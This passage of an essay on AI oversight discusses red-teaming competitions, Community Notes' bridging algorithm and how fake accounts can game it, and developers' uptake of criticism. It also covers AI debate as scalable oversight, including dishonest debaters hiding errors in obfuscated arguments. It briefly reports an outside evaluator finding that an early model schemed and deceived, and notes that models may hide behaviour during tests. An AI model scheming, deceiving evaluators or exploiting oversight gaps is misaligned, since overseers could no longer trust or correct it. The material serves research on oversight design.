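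Zou and colleagues describe the participants as "expert red teamers", and the top ten in 2025 won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The competitions were therefore partly a way of finding experts whom nobody had yet identified. That is a good argument for open entry, but it doesn't show whether the other 1,990 people added much.

To test whether a large open group finds more faults than a small professional team, an organiser could give both the same number of paid hours on the same systems. Independent judges would count the distinct faults each group found rather than its successful attempts. They should also count faults that nobody listed in advance, because an outsider's main advantage may be noticing something the organisers didn't think of. None of these red-teaming exercises made that comparison, and even a test like this could miss behaviour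 that a model hides during tests.

The competitions offer some practical lessons about fairness. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not favour or punish a particular company. In 2025, AI judges gave quick initial verdicts and people at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. AI companies helped pay for the prizes but did not decide the appeals. Newcomers could also win a prize for their first success, a cheap way to encourage people who have no reputation yet.

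Gray Swan now repeats the later competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. These rounds let new people enter and test new models, whereas a single competition covers only the models and participants of one month.

### How Community Notes weighs ratings

Competition organizers can often use a computer to check whether an attack worked. But people have to judge things a computer can't check, such as how serious a fault is, and someone then has to combine their opinions. The social media platform X combines opinions on a large scale in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes adding context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X says a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

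X uses a bridging algorithm, meaning one that favours notes liked by people who usually disagree. Each rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. The algorithm tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the terms plain names. The general mood, μ, is how favourable ratings are overall. The rater's friendliness, i<sub>u</sub>, is how generous that person usually is. The note's helpfulness is i<sub>n</sub>. The last two terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is large when the two match. The algorithm infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes, rather than asking anyone to declare them.

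A note can appear only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and it passes other checks, including one that requires a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 100 people rate a note. For simplicity, mood and friendliness add up to 0.3 for everyone, and every rater has a viewpoint of either −0.5 or 0.5. The 90 people at −0.5 all rate the note helpful, and the 10 people at 0.5 all rate it not helpful. Subtracting 0.3 from the ratings leaves 0.7 for the first group and −0.3 for the second, so the algorithm needs values that satisfy

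i<sub>n</sub> − 0.5f<sub>n</sub> = 0.7

i<sub>n</sub> + 0.5f<sub>n</sub> = −0.3

Adding the equations gives a helpfulness of 0.2, and the note's viewpoint is −1. The note stays hidden although 90 per cent of raters liked it. Suppose that 80 per cent of each group likes a different note and the rest rate it not helpful. Subtracting 0.3 from each group's average rating of 0.8 leaves 0.5, so the note's helpfulness is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0. This note can appear, although only 80 per cent of raters liked it.

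The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. This matters when only one side rates a note. If the 10 opponents had never rated the first note, many pairs of helpfulness and viewpoint values would fit the other 90 ratings equally well. The algorithm would choose the pair with the smallest penalty, a helpfulness of about 0.31 and a viewpoint of about −0.78, and the note would stay hidden. With equal penalties, it would choose a helpfulness of 0.56 and the note would pass the threshold. The unequal penalties therefore make the algorithm attribute one-sided praise to shared opinions unless ratings from the other side show otherwise.

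The same penalties hold back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that they work like giving every note about nine imaginary ratings with no helpfulness. If real raters score a note at r on average, after the adjustments for mood, friendliness and viewpoint, and there are k of them, then its helpfulness is roughly

r × k / (k + 9).

A note with an average of 0.7 needs 12 ratings to reach the helpfulness threshold of 0.40, and one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. Requiring this many ratings stops three friends from getting a note published, but it also delays good notes that few people have seen. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold, and found that about a third would pass if they received more ratings of the same quality.

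### How well the system works

The best available evidence on the accuracy of Community Notes is narrow. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, cite a 2024 study that found 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That is impressive, but medical claims often have authoritative sources that people on both sides can look up, and many disputes about AI systems lack such sources.

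In Laprevotte's data, X published about 11 per cent of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Notes also tend to arrive late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours in data up to January 2025. According to research cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), posts get about half as many reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer if it takes about 48 hours.

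Agreement can also break down once it has consequences. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed up to mid-2024 and found that 30.2 per cent later lost their helpful status. After a note appeared, people who shared its author's viewpoint gave it more support, and people with the opposite viewpoint gave it more negative ratings. In AI oversight, specialists might similarly agree that a fault is serious, then split into opposing groups once it threatens to delay a popular product.

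Another difficulty is that X's algorithm reduces each rater's viewpoint to a single number, "to avoid overfitting", as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. In practice this number usually reflects political orientation. The algorithm treats two people with different languages, jobs and illnesses as having the same viewpoint if they rate notes the same way. Bridging also can't make up for a note that nobody writes, a limitation that the paper *Community Notes* (2025) compares to Wikipedia's.

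An AI venue could therefore use bridging to rank proposals for changing a standard, where support from people who normally disagree is informative, but it should not use bridging to decide which fault reports staff investigate. Doctors and engineers who cannot read Somali might rate the nurse's report on the clinic chatbot as unhelpful, and the algorithm would then hide a real danger to patients because the report lacked broad support.

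### Losing standing for being outvoted

Community Notes also limits who may take part. In September 2022 it began scoring raters on whether their ratings agreed with a note's eventual status. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes, and writers lose that permission if at least three of their five latest notes end up with the status "not helpful". Contributors can therefore lose standing for being in the minority, even if they are right, whereas under Longino's tempered equality people lose it for ignoring arguments.

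Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Posts on controversial topics also received fewer notes than other posts. The researchers think people had started to rate the way they expected the majority to.

Other explanations are possible, since Elon Musk bought the company that October and the membership was changing. But people who were already rating before the rule took effect shifted more than those who joined afterwards, so new members alone can't explain the result. The finding at least gives AI panels a good reason not to reward reviewers for matching the final verdict, because a reviewer who expects such a reward will try to guess what the others think.

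Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable after the algorithm accounts for their viewpoint. A consistent dissenter would keep some influence, and in their tests this method predicted new ratings better than X's method. However, it doesn't measure engagement, since someone who votes along party lines without reading anything might be very predictable. An AI panel is small enough to use better evidence, such as how many seeded faults each reviewer caught and whether the reviewer answered objections.

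### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, but only people can rate them. In June 2026, X's own AI writer wrote 41 per cent of the proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X displayed, according to Miller and colleagues.

An AI writer must pass tests on practice notes before it can publish notes for people to rate. X checks the writer's 50 most recent practice notes, requiring working links in at least 95 per cent and no sign of abuse in at least 98 per cent. Another test estimates whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes. Once a writer qualifies, the number of notes it may submit each day depends on how its earlier notes fared. X's own AI writer has to meet the same requirements, which X set.

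In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average. Yet 13 per cent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes.

The likely explanation is timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. An AI venue that ranks fault reports by number of supporters would likewise put early reports ahead of better ones.

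Training a model on a community's verdicts also creates a problem. X trains its own AI writer on what raters found helpful in the past, and no one can tell from the ratings alone whether it has learned to be accurate or to please the raters.

### Fake accounts

An open vote needs some way to check that each account belongs to a different person. Suppose 200 people vote on whether a fault is serious enough to delay a release, and they favour delay by 140 to 60. Someone who wants the release to go ahead could reverse the result by voting from 81 fake accounts, which would make it 141 to 140 against delay.

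Bridging makes this kind of cheating harder, because extra votes from one viewpoint add little, but it doesn't make it impossible. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and X, tested the core algorithm in simulations with real past ratings. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, coordinated accounts could push up to 10.7 per cent over the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings. X has other safeguards that the simulations left out.

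X requires each rater to verify a phone number. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this costs a cheat about $3 a month per account, so ten accounts would cost about $30 a month. That may discourage a prankster, but not a company with millions of dollars at stake in a release.

Hostile raters can also hide good notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a minority of 5 to 20 per cent could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. X's algorithm tries to remove raters who often disagree with the consensus, but this stopped working once about 12 per cent of raters were consistently hostile, because they had changed the consensus that the algorithm was using to identify them.

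Making one kind of cheating harder can make another easier. Laprevotte designed a rule that would publish notes sooner by comparing their ratings with those of notes X had already published. Under this rule, one established account could suppress 5.6 per cent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 per cent, but five accounts could get 17.7 per cent of their targets published, up from 4.0 per cent. This would be a bad trade-off for votes to declare a system safe, but probably a good one for fault reports, since investigating a false report wastes a few hours and hiding a real one might lead to an injury.

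The most promising defence is to choose raters at random. X now asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes, and blocks a note if its score from that sample differs too much from its overall score. If X asks only 1 per cent of contributors about each note, a cheat needs about 100 times as many accounts, and the cost rises from $30 to roughly $3,000. But this works only if genuine members greatly outnumber the fakes. In the vote on the release, a random sample of the 300 accounts would still be about one-third fake, so a small AI panel has to check who its members are.

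Identity checks could frighten off the people with the most to lose, such as a developer's own employees. The venue can reduce this problem by checking identity only for votes and accepting anonymous fault reports, which staff can test without knowing who sent them. A university or another independent body could confirm that each voter is a real person and give the developer only the totals. That body should also ask who employs each voter, because a developer could reverse the result with 100 real employees just as easily as with fake accounts.

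## Making developers answer criticism

A developer can ignore a panel's verdict on an AI system even when the verdict is sound. Longino's uptake condition concerns whether criticism changes what people believe and do.

A change counts as uptake only if it follows from the criticism. A developer does not show uptake if it patches its model every week for its own reasons, or if it grants every request without checking whether the critic is right. Longino does not say how to measure uptake, so the measures below extend her condition.

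### Counting uptake

Suppose outsiders send a developer 400 flaw reports in a year, and an auditor follows them through to the end.

| Stage | Reports | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 400 | |
| Answered | 240 | 60% |
| Confirmed as faults | 90 | 38% |
| Fixed | 60 | 67% |
| Still fixed on retest | 45 | 75% |

The developer could truthfully announce that it answered 60 per cent of reports. A critic could point out that the same programme durably fixed only 45 of the 90 faults it confirmed.

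Neither figure measures how many real faults the developer wrongly rejected. The developer rejected 150 of the reports it answered and never replied to another 160. The critic's figure even improves if the developer rejects more reports. If it had confirmed only the 60 faults it was going to fix, its rate of durable fixes would have been 75 per cent instead of 50, but users would have been no safer.

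An auditor can use sampling to estimate how many valid reports the developer rejected or left unanswered. Suppose independent reviewers re-examine 50 of the 150 rejected reports, chosen at random, and find that 10 describe real faults. That suggests about 30 wrongful rejections, though with a sample this size the true number could easily be 20 or 45. If 12 reports in a sample of 40 unanswered ones also turn out to be right, that suggests another 48. On these estimates, the programme received about 168 reports of real faults and durably fixed 45 of them, or 27 per cent.

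The retest needs enough conversations to show whether the fix worked. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in 3 per cent of conversations and the developer's fix did nothing, there would still be a 54 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answer in 20 new conversations, and about a 5 per cent chance in 100. The tester should also vary the wording and repeat the test after the next model update, since new training can bring an old fault back.

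Showing that criticism caused the fixes is harder. The auditor could ask the developer for its list of faults known before the reports arrived. If 40 of the 60 fixed faults were already on the list, outsiders may have sped up those repairs, but they told the developer about only 20 new ones. The auditor should also record whether each report led to a new test or a changed release rule, because a developer that starts testing all its dosage advice has learned much more than one that fixes a single bad answer about insulin.

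### What happens to findings inside organisations

Reports from outsiders at least leave a record, but findings by a company's own testers can be lost before anybody logs them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes how this happens. After two pilot interviews, the researchers interviewed 15 people in China who do red teaming of generative AI or work closely with it. Six worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, and the others worked for outside testing firms or on government projects.

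Eleven described red teaming that started only after the software was built, and four described red teaming just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design is expensive and delays the product. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later.

Another tester's team attacked weather-prediction software. They got it to produce invented disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might help promote the product on social media. Then the team reached the back end and paused the sensors connected to the AI system, exploiting a weakness in the architecture that the defenders could not fix. According to the tester, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

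Nobody in these accounts formally rejected a finding. An auditor who saw only the final report might conclude that the team had found few faults, so auditors should also ask which tests managers stopped early, and why.

A third kind of failure is not retesting for old faults. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The engineers may have done so, but the purpose of a retest is to check.

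Companies may also fix only as much as a regulator is likely to notice. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". Red teamers are often in a poor position to object. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

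The researchers recruited participants through social networks and referrals in one country, and more than half had under a year's experience, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. But they suggest that a company can violate the uptake condition without anyone deciding to, by scheduling criticism for the week when it is hardest to act on.

### Criticism and three releases

Something similar happened publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because its other tests and its trials with users looked good. The testers' concerns had not delayed the release, but public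 criticism reversed it. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over concerns of this kind even when it could not measure them precisely. This promise changes OpenAI's procedure, so it is closer to what Longino asks for than the withdrawal was.

A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice and reported that it had largely dealt with the problem in the final version. In the auditor's terms, Anthropic answered the report, confirmed the problem and fixed it. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the fix was due to Apollo, since Anthropic's own staff were testing the model at the same time.

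In January 2026 people in many countries objected that Grok, the chatbot built into X, was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and regulators elsewhere began investigating. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The complaints were convincing enough on their own, but it probably helped that some of the people complaining had the power to block Grok.

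Three well-known cases are not a fair sample, because criticism that a developer ignored and no journalist picked up would be much harder to find.

### Deadlines, replies, appeals and vetoes

A developer that responds only to scandals does not reliably meet the uptake condition. Regulators, large customers or the developer itself, through a published policy, could create a duty to respond, and they would have to choose how strong to make it.

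A deadline is the weakest duty. On its own it mostly produces prompt acknowledgements, so it should apply to a decision: confirmed, rejected with reasons, or still under investigation with a date for the result. Missing the deadline should also have a consequence, such as treating an unanswered report as a confirmed fault until the developer shows otherwise. In the example above, the 160 unanswered reports would join the 90 confirmed ones, and the rate of durable fixes would drop from 50 to 18 per cent. The developer would have a strong reason to answer reports, but it would also have to rebut many baseless ones.

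Other people can judge a developer's reply to criticism if it is published. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. But the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to the department, and must give reasons for any refusal. The Board publishes whether it considers a response acceptable. An AI venue could copy this arrangement at little expense. It would work best on developers that care about their reputation. Published replies about dangerous flaws would have to leave out the details.

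Appeals to an outside body help critics whose reports the developer wrongly rejects. If critics appealed a tenth of the 150 rejections and each appeal took two days, the outside body would need about 30 working days a year, which is manageable. However, the people who appeal will tend to be confident, persistent and fluent in the developer's language, so the random sample of rejections is still needed to find wrongly rejected reports from other critics.

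Developers have the strongest duty to answer criticism when someone outside the company can block a release. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store, which put the company that made the app under a lot of pressure. Because Apple could block the release, it didn't need to persuade the product director that the faults mattered.

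A veto also makes mistakes more harmful. Wrongly blocking a medical chatbot leaves patients without a useful service, and whoever holds the veto will attract lobbying from the developer and its competitors. The power should probably be narrow. An outside panel might be allowed to delay a release for 14 days over a fault in the most serious category, and to extend the delay only by publishing its reasons. The developer should not be able to dismiss the panel members who voted for the delay. For minor faults, a published reply from the developer is probably enough.

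The developer can fulfill all of these duties without agreeing with the criticism. Rejecting a criticism satisfies the uptake condition as well as fixing the problem does, provided the developer gives reasons and the rejection survives an appeal.

### Criticism meant to exhaust

A duty to respond gives people a way to waste the developer's time. If five staff each spend 35 hours a week on flaw reports, and checking a report properly takes two hours, they can check 87 reports a week. Someone using an AI system to write one plausible report a minute could produce that many in under an hour and a half. A competitor might do this to delay a launch, and a well-meaning enthusiast might do it without checking what the system writes.

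In the best-known cases of obstructive criticism, the critics were the makers of the product. Cigarette manufacturers delayed regulation by spending decades disputing other people's evidence that smoking causes cancer and calling for more research. An AI developer could do the same by answering every serious report with questions about the sample size, the wording of the prompts and the reporter's qualifications, then asking for another study. Any rule against obstructive criticism therefore has to apply to developers as well as to outsiders.

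### How STOC protected its reviewers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, recently had to ration its attention after finding that AI tools had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee worries about a flood of submissions, a decline in their quality, and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

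The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. For 2027 the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. The committee has 99 members. If three members had to read each paper, each member would read about 24 papers with 800 submissions and about 48 with 1,600. Outside reviewers share the work, but they are also busy.

After long debate, the committee voted for several new rules, which it describes as experiments. No one may author more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, and the papers are public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits.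 Authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception to any of the rules, according to STOC's call for papers.

STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, slightly above the top of the committee's range. The rules may have prevented even more submissions, but they did not return the workload to its old level.

The machine-learning conference ICLR had a bigger problem, with 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. It decided to limit papers that have no reviewer among their authors. The previous year it had rejected a quarter of such papers without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with authors on the programme committee, though it acknowledges that many of these papers were excellent. STOC's limit of five is closer to tempered equality because it applies equally to a famous professor and an unknown student.

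Some of this would transfer to flaw reports. A venue could promise to read each person's first five reports a month in full. Of the rest, it would check only a random sample and any that describe an urgent danger. Everyone would keep the right to report, and nobody could take up the team's whole week from one account. People with many accounts could still get around the limit, though software that groups near-identical reports would catch some of them.

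Other parts would be harmful. An author asks STOC for a place at a prestigious conference and can reasonably do some work in return. A patient who reports a dangerous answer usually gets nothing. A compulsory video would deter many patients and expose employees who need to remain anonymous. A conference can reject a theorem because its author explains it badly, but a chatbot's insulin advice is just as dangerous when the report about it is badly written. A short description and a session number should be enough to start an investigation.

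### The dispute over inappropriate dissent

Limits on the number of objections don't help with a critic who sends one and never accepts the answer. Philosophers have argued for years about whether a community may stop listening to such a critic.

Longino thinks people who fail to engage with criticism lose their standing. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong write in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent* that creationists are one of her examples, and that she thinks their claims do not count as scientific knowledge because their commitment to salvation insulates their aims from outside criticism. The paper adds that the failure can be subtle, since people may take up selected criticisms for rhetorical effect and still protect their core beliefs from any challenge. A developer could do this by fixing dozens of embarrassing jokes in its model's output while refusing to discuss whether its main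 safety test works.

Borgerson thinks that a tightened version of Longino's conditions can cope with manufactured uncertainty. Fernández Pinto is less optimistic, and argues in *Commercialization and the Limits of Critical Contextual Empiricism* that Longino's approach has important limitations as a guide for current research. Money is one obvious difficulty, because a company with a large budget can appear to engage with criticism by paying people to answer every point politely and at length for years.

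Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín examined the two tests that philosophers most often propose for appropriate dissent: dissenters must respond to criticism of their own views, and they must share some standards with the people they criticise. They concluded that neither test works. Both could go wrong in AI oversight, because in a long dispute each side will say the other has not responded, and a developer could use the second test to dismiss anyone who challenges its standards.

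Boaz Miller replied in 2021 that people can still identify inappropriate dissent by looking for a politically illegitimate process behind it, an unjust distribution of the risks of being wrong, and demands for evidence outside the range that the field accepts. The last two are the most useful for AI. If a developer wants 10,000 examples of a dangerous dose before it acts, its demand is far outside normal medical practice, and patients bear the risk while it waits. A critic who demands proof that a chatbot will never make a mistake also asks for something no field requires. Judging the process behind a criticism is riskier because it invites speculation about motives, and a competitor's report may be correct even if it is malicious.

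Before deciding that a critic is unreasonable, the parties should check that they disagree about the same thing. King and colleagues warn against "misidentified dissent", in which people frame a dispute as two opposing camps without working out what kind of disagreement it is. In an example they take from Longino, one group of researchers exposes frog eggs to ultraviolet light in a laboratory, while another measures whether ultraviolet light has increased over time. If the first group finds that the light harms eggs and the second finds no increase, both can be right. Similarly, if a chatbot has gained users, its developer may find that it gives dangerous advice less often than last year, while a hospital finds that more patients are following such advice.

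### When a developer may stop replying

The arguments above suggest a rule, though none of these philosophers proposes it. A developer may stop replying to a criticism once it has published an answer that outsiders can check, the critic has had a chance to respond, and any response contains nothing new. New evidence, a new argument or a newly affected group reopens the matter.

The rule applies to each criticism separately, even when the same person sends them all. Suppose someone writes 40 letters complaining that a chatbot's insulin advice is unsafe. The developer publishes the results of 500 test conversations, and the 41st letter repeats the original complaint. The developer can file that letter and any later copies without replying. But if the 42nd letter includes a conversation between the chatbot and a fasting patient, and none of the 500 tests covered fasting, the developer has to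 look at it.

The developer's answer should be more thorough when the possible harm is greater. A paragraph might be enough for a complaint about tone. For a complaint about insulin, the developer should do most of the testing, since it has the model, the records and the money. Kristina Rolin has argued that uptake should include a fair distribution of this kind of work, and it would be unfair to expect a patient to run 500 conversations.

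The developer should not make the final decision, because it benefits from closing complaints. Its staff could suspend their replies, but the critic could then appeal once to a reviewer whom the developer neither chose nor employs. The reviewer would read the exchange and decide within, say, ten working days whether the published answer addresses the criticism. A serious fault would stay on the public list in the meantime. The reviewer could also hear complaints that the developer is stalling, and could declare a fault confirmed if the developer's latest request for evidence adds nothing to its previous ones.

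Most people won't appeal, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of closed complaints each quarter. If more than one in ten of them should have stayed open, the developer could lose the right to close complaints by itself for the next six months.

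## Using AI systems as critics

The procedures for answering criticism depend on having enough people to criticise, but AI systems may produce more work than people can check. Törnberg notes that research used to take so much effort that reviewers could roughly keep up with it, whereas AI agents can generate scientific claims at scale without a matching increase in reliable scrutiny. An AI company could have the same problem with its own code. If 200 agents each finish ten tasks a day, and a person needs an hour to review each task, the company needs 250 full-time reviewers.

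Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if they can't understand the work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that mistakes get harder to find as models become more capable, so people may increasingly leave the search to other AI systems. AI critics are fast and cheap, and some are better than their human judges at the task under review. But a judge who can't do the task also can't easily tell whether a critic is right.

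### How debate is supposed to work

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is the best-known answer to this difficulty. Two equally capable AI systems take turns defending opposite answers to a question, and each can read what the other has said. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, then decides which is right. If the developer uses debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

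Each debater therefore has a reason to expose the other's errors. Suppose the question is whether a 40,000-line program sends users' passwords to an outside server. One debater says it doesn't, and the other says it does and points to line 31,207. The judge can't read the whole program, but can read that line and hear both debaters explain it. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

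The 2018 paper also gave a mathematical argument that two advisers can help a judge more than one can. Suppose a judge wants to know whether White can force a win within 40 moves in a game like chess. A single adviser would have to show how White should answer everything Black might do. If Black has 30 options at each move, there are 30<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>59</sup>, lines of play to cover. In a debate, one AI system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. When both play perfectly, White wins that game if and only if White can force a win.

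In complexity theory, a judge with limited time and one adviser can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once presented. With debate, the same judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger. But the proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly, and real AI systems miss good moves.

### Arguments too long to refute

A debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and uses the example of testing whether a number is prime.

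Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding either factor. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and divides this claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. Together the ranges run up to the number's square root. Only one range contains the smaller prime, so 999 of the claims are true. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which is impractical at this size. A guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

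The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, so closer questioning won't reveal that it is hiding anything. A long argument that an AI system is safe could have the same structure, with hundreds of steps that each look fine.

Prover-estimator debate makes the honest side's job easier. One debater, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, without identifying the false one. The prover then argues that particular estimates are too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give every claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, which implies that about one of the thousand is false. The prover can't exploit these estimates because it can't identify which one is badly wrong.

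Under certain assumptions, an honest debater in this protocol can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. One is that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Some honest arguments may not be stable, such as a long proof that fails if any one step is slightly doubtful.

### People and weaker models as judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In early experiments, the AI systems could read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped by bringing out the relevant passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the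 researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to argue for. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of this comparison were mixed when everyone had the same information.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who already had strong opinions, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Each person answered, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and the consultant were all copies of GPT-4o, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

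In 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Consultancy did the most damage when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right. In 140 such sessions, only 49 per cent of judges kept the right answer. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and about five points among sceptics, though the smaller advantage could be due to chance. In their conference abstract, Rahman and colleagues report an overall advantage of 4 to 10 per cent across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

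However, a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. In practice, people would ask an AI system for its best answer, which would usually be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this harder comparison in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

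The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The guiding questions didn't help, since people who had them were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have done at least as well. Specialists later judged that only 39 per cent of the guiding questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

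Recchia and colleagues tried a very short form of debate in a separate experiment with 192 people and an older model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who chatted with it and 73 per cent for people who also saw one argument for each answer. The researchers didn't test debates with several rounds, but they knew of no published test in which a method of this kind, with human judges, had beaten a leading model that chose its own answer. An oversight team could reduce this bias by asking reviewers for a verdict before they see the AI system's answer.

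In the largest recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge saw only one discussion, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

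The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. There were only two possible answers, so a group that starts at 41 per cent accuracy would rise to about 50 per cent even if debate made everyone answer at random. The final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is also too low for a decision about safety. Judgments made after a debate with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 28 per cent of the total.

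Carro and colleagues also let some judges discuss the debate in groups of two to four with a coordinator. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after. Combining people's separate verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence did slightly better, at 65.3 per cent. These results favour counting votes over discussion, which fits poorly with Longino's view. But the discussions were a weak version of what she means by criticism, because they lasted at most ten minutes, none of the participants was an expert on the topic, and nobody had to answer an objection.

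AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A debate format that helps people may not help the model a developer wants to use in their place.

### The value of a first critique

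Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako of Palaestra Research, with Naman Goyal, studied when debate helps an AI judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a strong model proposes a solution, a second copy of it agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) later added mathematics.

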